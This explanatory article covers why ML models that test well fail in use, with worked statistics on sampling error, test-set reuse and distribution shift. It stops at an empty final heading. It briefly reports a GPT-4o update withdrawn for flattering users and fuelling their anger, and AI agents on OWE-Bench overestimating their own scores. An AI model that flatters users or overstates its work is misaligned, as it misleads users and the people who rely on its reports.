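# Premature deployment of machine-learning models: why good test results are followed by failures in use

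## What it means to deploy a model too early

Premature deployment is the release of a machine-learning model on evidence that does not justify its developers' confidence in it. A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rule from examples, in a stage called training. For instance, a spam filter can be trained on thousands of emails that people have marked as spam or as wanted. Training produces a pattern that separates the two, which the filter then applies to new mail. Developers hold back some of the examples as a test set and count how often the trained model gets those right. Because these examples were not used in training, the count estimates how well the model will do in production, where it serves real users or makes real decisions.

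Test results can be a badly wrong estimate of how a model will behave in use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts how the company released an update of GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant, in April 2025 after generally good test results, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users and fuelled their anger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap" for general-purpose AI, meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be. The tests often seem to overstate a system's usefulness because they leave out much of what makes real tasks complicated.

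### From candidate to release

OpenAI's description of how it tested a candidate model for ChatGPT in the spring of 2025 is a good example of a large developer's process. Staff began with offline evaluation, which uses stored examples rather than real use. They scored the model's answers in mathematics, coding, conversation and other areas, and treated the scores as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced colleagues also spent long sessions with the model to get a feel for its behaviour, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests looked for answers that would help a malicious user and for bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health. These tests could block a launch, whereas tests for fabrication and deception mostly served to track progress.

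A candidate that passes goes into an A/B test, which gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If the results look good, the developer releases the model to everyone.

Developers have other ways to limit the damage from a bad version. In a shadow run, the new model works on live inputs but its outputs are not acted on. A canary release gives the new version to a small share of traffic first, and widens the share only if nothing goes wrong. Rollback returns users to the previous version. All three are useful because some defects will get through testing. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its guide for engineers who keep its services running, explains that test environments never quite match production and that tests probably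 do not cover every situation. Hilton (2017) reports in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* that Google's engineers therefore assume any new release may contain a bug.

### What makes a release premature

The definition refers to the evidence and the confidence developers had on the day of release. Their confidence shows in how many people get the model at once, which decisions it makes without a human check, and how hard it would be to withdraw. The same evidence can therefore justify one release and not another. Good results on 200 X-rays from one hospital might be enough to justify a shadow run at the hospital next door, where the model's output wouldn't affect care, but nowhere near enough to justify replacing the radiologists.

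Overconfidence can be measured by comparing a forecast recorded in advance with the result. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks for AI agents (models that carry out work over many steps), asked fourteen models to forecast how their finished work would score on hidden test cases. All fourteen overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the true score 80% of the time. The score fell within the range in 55% of runs and below it in 44%. These forecasts concern the models' own work, so they don't measure overconfidence in human developers, but a developer who relies on an agent's assessment that its work is ready will make the same error.

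A failure after release does not prove that the release was premature. Suppose a developer tests thoroughly, correctly estimates a 2% chance of a serious fault, judges the risk worth taking and keeps the old version ready to restore. About one in fifty such releases will still go wrong through bad luck.

Faults that the developer knew about and accepted are also a separate matter. Google's engineers hold that 100% is never the right target for reliability. They set a lower target, call the amount of failure it allows an "error budget", and release as fast as that budget permits. If the makers of a speech recogniser knew and said that it mishears one word in twenty, critics may still think that is too many errors, but more testing would not settle how many users should have to put up with. Conversely, a release based on thin evidence is premature even if it happens to go well.

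The definition is hard to apply fairly, because knowing the outcome affects how people judge a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions with the odds stated. In one, a physician decides to perform a heart operation that relieves pain and raises life expectancy from 65 to 70, but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found the effect, at roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. It appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

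Hindsight bias, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975, adds to the effect of this one. People who know how something turned out overestimate how likely that outcome would have seemed beforehand. Together, the two biases make a fault look foreseeable and the developer look careless.

Outcomes do give some information about the quality of a decision, as Baron and Hershey grant. When people judging a decision don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is reasonable initial evidence that the decision was bad, and the results of many similar decisions reveal the true odds. Outsiders are usually in that position with AI companies, which have commercial reasons to keep much of their information private. A failure is therefore a good reason to ask what test results the developer had when it released the model, because whether the release was premature depends on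 them.

### Five ways a good result can mislead

A test score is an average, and writing the average out shows where it can go wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical account of what such scores can support, start from the error of a model f on a test set of n examples, each an input x with its correct answer y:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures the distance between the model's output f(X) and the correct answer Y. A developer wants to know R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average error over the whole population that the examples represent. The average error on the test examples is a reliable estimate of R(f) if the examples are numerous enough, are drawn independently from that population, and have not influenced the model. The estimate supports conclusions about the real task only if ℓ also reflects success at that task, and it applies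 only to f, the model that was tested.

A poor model can score well on a test with too few examples, which may falsely reassure the person testing it. A spam filter that misjudges one email in ten will make no mistakes on a test of twenty emails about one time in eight.

Test data may also differ from production data. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to obtain, so the company used blood from university students as its healthy comparison. The textbook's writers told the company that a model could separate the two groups almost perfectly. But it could do so by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, which would not separate the sick from the healthy among real patients.

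A measure that misses what matters can give the worse model a higher score. ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition, counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer sitting in a street, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" count as correct. Guessing two other breeds of schnauzer, a mailbox, a street sign and an Irish terrier is far more sensible but counts as wrong.

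*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) tested how often a mismatched measure leads to wrong decisions in materials science. It took 15 public models' scores for predicting the energy involved in forming a material and used them to make decisions about its band gap, which governs how the material conducts electricity. About 20% of the decisions were wrong. A more cautious rule allowed a decision only when the evidence settled the matter, which was in 2.5% of cases, and required a new measurement in the rest. This reduced errors to about 0.1%, but it was worthwhile only where one measurement cost less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision.

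A test score can also be too high because developers have reused the test set or because it has leaked. Reuse is the milder problem. A team that tries fifty versions of a model on the same test set and keeps the best one has partly selected for luck. Data leakage means that the training or test data contain information that would not be available in real use, or that gives the answers away. In *OWE-Bench*, three of the strongest models scored 64 on the cases they could see while working and 48 on the hidden ones, which gives an idea of how much a score on familiar cases can overstate performance. Part of that gap has another cause, since some hidden cases came from new machines or new regions and so also differed from the visible data.

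The system a developer tests may differ from the one it ships. For example, a developer might test a translation model on its own servers, compress it to fit on a phone, and ship the compressed copy, relying on the original's test score. The system can differ even if the model is unchanged. A chatbot's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions and on what it stores about the user, so a test that leaves these out does not test the system people will use.

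### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers built or tested a model on and the data it receives in production. It takes several forms, which need different remedies. Researchers long used inconsistent names for these forms. A 2012 review by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, which *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) summarises, settled on three.

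In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of correct answers for any given input, p(y|x), stays the same. This happens, for example, when a model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs is used on cartoons.

In prior probability shift, or label shift, the frequency of each class changes but its usual appearance does not, so p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, built in August from data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients. In January it flags 5%, and the true figure is probably higher because the model was trained on data in which pneumonia was much rarer.

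Suppose a certain shadow on an X-ray is a hundred times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. In August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, about 9% of those with the shadow have it. In January, when 5% of patients have the disease, about 84% of those with the shadow do. The shadow looks the same in both months, so a model that still uses the August odds will miss most of the January cases.

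Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a translation system that is correct in one region can be wrong in another. Releasing a model can also cause concept shift. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender that learns from its model that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in sneakers. Once the lender acts on this, all applicants wear Oxfords, and the shoes no longer predict repayment.

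Concept shift is also the hardest of the three to notice. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight, the incoming pictures would look the same as before, and only newly labelled pictures would reveal the change. For the other two kinds, statisticians can often correct a model by giving more weight to the training examples that resemble the new conditions. A single event can, however, cause more than one kind of shift. When hospitals adopted new diagnosis codes during the coronavirus pandemic, both the mix of codes and the relations between them changed, and *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* reports that prediction models built on the older codes got worse from 2020 onwards.

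### What each kind of evidence can show

Statistical theory gives the size of the error to expect in a test score when its assumptions hold, but it cannot establish whether they hold in a given hospital or company. Controlled experiments can identify causes, because the experimenter changes one feature of the data and measures the change in the score, but they do not show how often the same thing happens in practice. Estimating that frequency requires independent studies of models in use, which cover only the models that someone chose to study. External validation, which tests a model on data from a place or period that its developers did not use to build it, is especially important.

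Case reports are useful for explaining how releases fail, but they are a poor guide to how often, because inquiries rarely follow a release that went well. The fullest account also often comes from the company that made the mistake. Interviews record what practitioners do and believe, which may differ from what works. The most direct evidence comes from predictions that developers write down before a release and check afterwards, because these test the pre-release judgement itself.

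Much of the published advice on good practice meets none of these standards. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and industry sources on monitoring released models, counted 45 sources that claimed success in production without reporting any evaluation, and nine that reported a live test. Most of the 45 were websites of companies that sell monitoring tools.

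## What a test score can and cannot guarantee

A developer who tests a model on 1,000 examples and counts 900 right answers would probably have counted a slightly different number on another 1,000. Statistical theory gives the likely size of that difference if the examples resemble the data the model will receive in use and the developer has not already used them in developing the model.

### Sampling error

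Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share it would get right over the whole population of cases. A single score then has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has a variance n times smaller. The square root of that is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

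SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows p, so the developer uses the measured accuracy in its place. For a measured accuracy of 90% on 1,000 examples, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.95 points. In large samples the measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time, so the developer can report 90% give or take 1.9 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many examples. The margin is much wider for any small group within the test set. If only 50 of the 1,000 examples are patients over eighty, and the model gets 45 of them right, its accuracy for that group is 90% give or take about 8 points.

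The formula assumes that the examples are independent, and many tests break that assumption. Reading-comprehension tests ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction from the social sciences. It adds to the squared standard error a term for every pair of questions i and j in the same group c:

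SE²(grouped) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ,c − s̄)(sⱼ,c − s̄)

Here s is the score on a question and s̄ is the average score. If a model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller applied the correction to results from models made by Anthropic, his employer, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 points to 1.34. The same problem arises when a medical test set has ten X-rays from each patient.

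### Failures too rare to show up in a test

If a test finds no failures at all, the measured accuracy is 100% and the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the test had proved the model perfect. Rare failures need a different calculation. Suppose the model fails on a share q of uses, independently each time. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

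(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is about −q, so q ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model with no failures in 1,000 trials could still be failing 0.3% of the time, which would be 3,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. Ruling out more than one failure a day at that scale would take three million trials without a failure.

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

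Even 275 million miles is optimistic, because good cars would often fail the test. Cars half as deadly as human drivers would cause one or two deaths over that distance on average, and would have only about a 22% chance of causing none. If a developer accepts that some deaths will occur and wants to estimate the rate to within 20%, the test has to include about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock put the distance required at 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to test whether the cars injure people less often than human drivers do.

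*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all based such estimates on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection seems right for Mobileye's figure of 30 billion miles to show a 99.9% improvement, since cars that safe would be expected to kill less than one person over that distance. It matters much less for the two RAND figures above. The 275 million miles come from the exact formula for zero failures, and the other figure involves 96 deaths, which is enough for the normal approximation to work well.

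A deeper objection is that developers have evidence about a car besides its mileage before they put it on the road. They have design reviews, simulations and track tests, and a statistician can combine that earlier evidence with the road results. A co-author of one such re-analysis, writing in a 2025 mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, considers this approach more realistic but concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. The confidence justified after a period of safe driving still depends heavily on how much the earlier evidence justified.

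Common harms have since become measurable, but only in cars already carrying passengers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a difference of 544 crashes, which implies about 120 instead of about 660. It also reports 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, a difference of 35, which implies about three instead of 38. The second percentage is much less certain because it is based on so few crashes. Both are the company's own figures, and they could not have been part of the case for putting the cars into service.

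### Detecting a small regression

Most releases replace a version that already works, so developers usually need to know whether the new one is worse. This takes more data than measuring a single model, because both scores are uncertain. It also means choosing how often to accept each kind of mistake. By convention, testers allow a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of a given size. If the two versions answer separate sets of questions, the number of questions each needs is

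n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For a fall from 80% to 77%, this gives about 2,900 questions per version. With 500 per version, the chance of noticing the same fall is only about 21%. A developer who runs the smaller test and finds "no significant difference" has learned very little about whether the new version is three points worse.

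Giving both versions the same questions is cheaper. Some questions are hard for any model and some are easy for all of them, so part of the luck in a score comes from which questions happened to be on the test. When the versions sit the same test, that luck affects both and mostly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Statisticians call this a paired comparison, and its variance is

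Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov, is larger the more the two versions succeed and fail on the same questions.

When answers are simply right or wrong, only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help show which version is better. Suppose that, of all the test questions, 10% go from right to wrong in the new version and 7% go from wrong to right. The score falls by three points, and about 1,500 questions are enough to detect the fall with 80% power. If a smaller update turns 5% wrong and 2% right, the score falls by the same amount, but about 600 questions are enough. Small updates are therefore the easiest to check well, as long as the developer has kept the old version's answer to each question and not just its total score.

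Miller works through a similar case with fractional scores and a moderate correlation between the models. He finds that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and concludes that new language-model tests should have at least 1,000.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Developers rarely test only one model. Suppose they train 20 models, all of them truly 80% accurate, and test each on 500 examples. The scores will scatter around 80% with a standard error of 1.8 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, or 3.3 points here. The top model will therefore score about 83% on the test but about 80% on fresh data. In practice the gap tends to be smaller, because models from one team usually make many of the same mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together.

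A developer who knows how many models were tried can allow for the selection. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions, start from a standard bound. If a developer tests k models on n examples, the chance that any of the k measured error rates is off by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 500 examples and one model, this bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the score is within 6.1 points of the true value. The margin is 8.2 points for 20 models and 10.3 for 1,000. These margins are wider than those from the standard error because the bound requires fewer assumptions, but they grow very slowly with the number of models, so a developer could compare a thousand candidates on one test set with a modest loss of precision.

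### Reusing a test set

The bound holds only if the developer finalized all the models before looking at any scores. Normally developers look at the first results, change something, and test again. Each new model then depends partly on the test set, so its score is no longer an unbiased estimate.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how quickly reusing a test set can make its score misleading. They generated 20,000 artificial cases, half for training and half for testing. Each case had 10,000 random numbers and one of two labels, chosen at random, so no model could truly do better than 50%. Following a fairly ordinary procedure, they looked for numbers that correlated with the label in the training data, checked each correlation on the test set, and kept a number only if both correlations were strong enough and had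 the same direction. They then let the best 500 numbers vote on the label. The resulting model scored over 63% on the test set.

Each number that passed the check had correlated with the test labels by chance. One such number has a tiny effect, but the procedure collected 500 of them. Cross-validation, which averages results over different splits of the data, would not have helped, because the procedure would still have used the same data to choose the numbers and to judge the result.

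Blum and Hardt describe a way to inflate a competition score deliberately. Kaggle, a company that hosts competitions, publishes the test cases without their labels and gives each entry a public score. An entrant can submit k lists of random guesses, keep those that score above 50%, and take a majority vote among them. Each remaining list matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The gap between the public score and the true accuracy grows in proportion to √(k/n), where n is the number of hidden labels used for the public score. By a rough calculation, 1,000 submissions against 4,000 hidden labels would raise the public score from 50% to about 61%, although the entrant has learned nothing about the task.

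Both papers offer a remedy that limits how much information the test set reveals. In the method of Dwork and colleagues, the analyst can query the test set only through a procedure called Thresholdout, which compares each result on the training data with the result on the test set. If the two are close, it returns only the training figure, which confirms that they agree. If they differ, it returns the test figure with random noise added. The number of questions an analyst can safely ask grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as few of the training results fail to hold on the test set. In the random-label experiment, the method's estimate was accurate to within about four points, although Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than their proof requires.

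Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler. It publishes an entrant's new score only if that score beats their previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Its worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions rather than the square root.

It is less clear how often ordinary reuse does serious damage. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. Scores on the 3,600 public test cases were close to scores on 8,400 cases that the organisers had kept private, and the differences were within what chance would produce. They suggest that people who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one are, in effect, already following the Ladder. The worst case requires someone to exploit small changes in the score, as the voting trick does. One competition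 can't establish this in general, and Kaggle restricts how often teams may submit. Experiments with newly collected test sets are needed to measure how far scores fall in practice.

### When production data differ from test data

Even a large, untouched test set measures accuracy only on the kind of data it contains. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on one group of users and 60% of the time on another. If 90% of users are in the first group, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. If the groups are equal in size, it falls to 77.5%, although the model does as well on each group as before. A developer who has measured both groups separately can calculate overall accuracy in advance for any mix, which is a good reason to report accuracy by group.

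Production data usually differ in ways that nobody has sorted into groups. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a model can then do. For a model h that puts inputs into one of two classes,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the model's error rate on data like the test data, and ε_T(h) is its error rate in production. The term λ is the lowest sum of these two error rates that any single model of the same type can achieve. The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the inputs differ between the two settings, as far as models of this type can detect. It is twice the largest difference, across all pairs of such models, between how often the two models disagree in testing and how often they disagree in production.

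Suppose, for example, that the developer's model is wrong on 5% of test cases, the best joint model is wrong on 2% in each setting, and half the divergence is 10 points. In testing, the two models can disagree on at most 5 + 2 = 7% of cases, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. In production, they can disagree on at most 7 + 10 = 17%. The best joint model is wrong on 2% of production cases, so the developer's model is wrong on at most 17 + 2 = 19%.

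The bound shows what must hold for a test score to carry over to production, but it seldom yields a useful number. Developers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a model to tell test inputs from production inputs. If that is easy, as it may well be for X-rays from two hospitals with different scanners, half the divergence approaches 100 points and the bound allows any error rate in production. The estimate also needs a safety margin, which the published formula puts at about 57 points for a very simple type of model (with a complexity, or "VC dimension", of 10) and 10,000 inputs from each setting. Developers can't estimate λ without correct answers from production, which they don't have before release. In the earlier case of the swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, λ would be 100%, because any model's error rates in the two settings would add up to 100%.

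*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a developer who has no production labels cannot generally determine a model's production accuracy without assuming something about the model or the shift between test and production data. Even complete knowledge of the labeled test data and the production inputs is enough only if it uniquely determines the correct answers in production, p(y|x), which in general it does not.

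Two ordinary assumptions about how the data has changed can lead to different estimates of a model's accuracy, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 10% of patients in a test set have pneumonia, a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever it finds the shadow. The model is right 89% of the time, and 17% of the X-rays show the shadow. At a new hospital, 45% of them do. This could be label shift, where pneumonia is more common but looks the same on an X-ray. Half the patients would then have it, and the model would be right 85% of the time. It could also be covariate shift, where more patients have shadows, but patients with and without a shadow are each as likely to be ill as before. The model would then be right only 75% of the time. The X-rays alone fit both explanations equally well, so choosing between them requires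 finding out how many of the patients are ill.

Approximate methods can still work when the shift is of a familiar kind. Garg and colleagues propose one that uses the model's confidence in each answer. If the model is wrong on 10% of test cases, the developer finds the confidence level below which 10% of test cases fall. If 25% of production cases fall below the same level, the estimated accuracy there is 75%. Across several collections of images and text, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Their proof implies that the method must fail for some shifts, and a developer with no production labels would get no warning when it did.

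### Error bars for language-model tests

Language models add a source of error that older classifiers mostly lack, because they can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two kinds of luck in a score:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from which questions happened to be on the test, and prediction variance from which answers the model happened to give.

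Chance variation in a model's answers can make a test score misleading. In *LLM regression testing* (2026), Arnob, an engineer at the software company Verne, ran a small language model ten times on the same 150 school maths problems without changing anything. Its accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Ten of the 45 possible pairs of runs differed by three points or more, so a team that treated a three-point drop as a regression would have raised a false alarm for 22% of the pairs. A paired test, which compares results problem by problem, raised none, but with a single run it could reliably detect only real changes of about eight points or more. The experiment was small and used only one model, but the size of the effect is about what theory predicts.

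Repeating each question and averaging the results reduces prediction variance. Wang compared models in pairs across many tests and found that prediction variance was typically larger than the variance from the choice of questions, so averaging helps a good deal. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models that each get about half the questions right must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the developer treats their scores as separate samples. Pairing the questions lowers this to 8 points, and averaging as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. The developer has to run the models more often but doesn't need to write new questions. Wang's data cover only tests with right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not hold for qualities such as tone.

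Averaging over repeated runs doesn't reduce the error that comes from which questions happen to be on the test. Wang gives the example of two models that each answer a given question the same way every time, and that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. The second model would come out ahead in each of a thousand repeats, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Some published error bars are too narrow because they are calculated only from repeated runs.

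Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its answers, to make scores vary less, unless the developer intends to release the model at that setting. Lowering it changes the system under test, and can turn variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions, which repetition cannot remove. In Arnob's experiment, setting the temperature to zero narrowed the range of scores to 0.67 points, but one problem still got different answers in different runs.

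The uncertainty is greatest in tests of agents, which often have few tasks because each takes so long to build and run. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, has fewer than 100. Even with 100 independent tasks, a success rate of 50% would be uncertain by about 10 points either way. One defence of such small tests is that each success is informative, because nobody solves a hard task by guessing. Wang accepts this for extreme cases, such as a solution to a famous open problem. But once models solve some of the tasks and fail others, the small number of tasks again limits how precise the score can be, and hours of an agent's work produce only one pass or fail. Wang suggests that tests this small should record more about each attempt than whether it succeeded.

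## Experiments that change the test data and watch the score

Theory shows that reusing a test set can inflate a model's score and that a shift in the data can make the score worthless, but it doesn't show how much either matters in practice. Researchers can measure this by changing the test data in a known way and rescoring models that were scored on the original data.

### New test sets built to the old recipe

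For almost ten years, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same test images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs. If reusing test images does serious damage, it should have done so there. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each collection in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took images from the original sources, gave the labellers the original instructions, and for ImageNet used only photographs uploaded in about the same years as the originals. They then tested existing models on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

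Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The fall has three possible parts:

A(old test) − A(new test) = [A(old test) − A(old population)] + [A(old population) − A(new population)] + [A(new population) − A(new test)]

Here A is accuracy, and each "population" is the imagined supply of images that a test set is drawn from. The first bracket is the effect of reuse, the second is that of distribution shift, and the third is sampling error. With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one percentage point either way, so nearly all the fall in accuracy must come from reuse or shift.

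To tell these two apart, Recht and colleagues compared the models with each other. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old test images. If tuning had mainly fitted them to those images, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones. Instead, each extra point on the old test went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. The ranking also hardly changed, with the top CIFAR-10 model staying first and the top ImageNet model coming third.

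Reuse therefore seems to have done much less harm than in the random-label experiment of Dwork and colleagues. Researchers may in effect have followed the Ladder, as Blum and Hardt suggested. The models may also have been so similar to each other that luck added little to the highest scores. The experiment can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount, since that wouldn't change the ranking.

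Recht and colleagues found direct evidence that a small shift can cause a fall of this size. They showed each candidate photograph to at least ten paid workers, who picked out the images that belonged to a given class. They then built three ImageNet test sets, all correctly labelled, that differed in how often workers had picked the images. When workers had picked them 93% of the time on average, the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. At 85% they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 73% they scored 11.8 points lower. Changing how obvious the photographs had to be therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points, as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest of nearly all the neural networks tested.

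Scores fell most on the set meant to match the original images, which workers picked 71% of the time. The match was probably imperfect because, with so few workers per image, some unclear photographs will have reached the required frequency by luck. That would make the new set harder than its average frequency suggests.

### Predicting one score from another

The orderly way in which scores fell has a simple possible explanation. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ and every model a skill s, and the model gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). The function Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

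accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the input to Φ falls by the same amount for every model. More accurate models lose fewer percentage points because Φ is nearly flat close to 100%. A fall of 0.45 would take the best CIFAR-10 model from 98.4% to 95.5%, and a much older type of model from 85.6% to 73.0%. The measured results were 95.5% and 73.1%. Recht and colleagues offer this account as an illustration, not as the true cause.

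The same regularity appears under larger shifts. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and scored each on familiar and shifted data. They converted the accuracies with the inverse of Φ and fitted a straight line, which accounted for 99.6% of the variation in scores on the new ImageNet test and 98.4% in a task of classifying land use from satellite images taken at least three years after the training images. Scores on the shifted data were well below those on familiar data but could still be predicted from them, which the bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not imply.

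Under some shifts, accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues tested tumour-detection models on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on the new ones. When the researchers added random noise to the CIFAR-10 images, a line relating accuracy on the original images to accuracy on the noisy ones accounted for only 44% of the variation. It accounted for 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relationship, so that the models that do best on familiar data do worst on shifted data.

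Without labelled examples from the new setting, a developer can't fit the line relating test scores to scores in that setting, and doesn't know whether the product's shift is more like the one in the satellite images or the one in the tissue slides.

### Shifts taken from real applications

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which the shift comes from an actual use of machine learning, such as a new hospital or a later year. Standard models did worse on the shifted data in all ten. Five of the results, as percentages, were:

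| Task | Shifted data | Comparison score | Score on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Finding heads of wheat in photographs | A new continent | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Detecting toxic comments | Worst-served demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Completing computer code | New software projects | 75.4 | 67.9 |

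A model's score can fall on new data because of the shift or because the new data are harder for any model. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. To separate the two causes, Koh and colleagues tested two models on the same North American fields, one trained only on European fields and the other on a mixture that included North American ones. The European-only model scored 49.6% and the other 63.3%, so the gap of about 14 points comes from the first model's lack of North American training data. They made the same kind of comparison for land use. For the other three tasks in the table, they used held-out familiar data or an average over all groups, so some of those gaps may reflect harder cases.

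They also tried three training methods designed to cope with shifts. Only the toxic-comment task improved substantially, with a method that minimises error on the worst-served group during training. It raised that group's accuracy from 56% to 70%.

Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large falls in score, so the ten falls out of ten can't be used to estimate how often shifts do damage. They left out several realistic shifts that made little difference, including some that they tested on judging the sentiment of reviews and on recognising objects on roads in different places.

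Success against an artificial shift also does not reliably carry over to a real one. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that withstood corrupted images did not withstand a change of dataset. In another case, a method that made models more robust on a standard set of photographs consistently made them less robust on satellite images. A medical model that has been tested on blurred X-rays still needs to be tested on X-rays from the next hospital that will use it.

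### Equal scores, different behaviour

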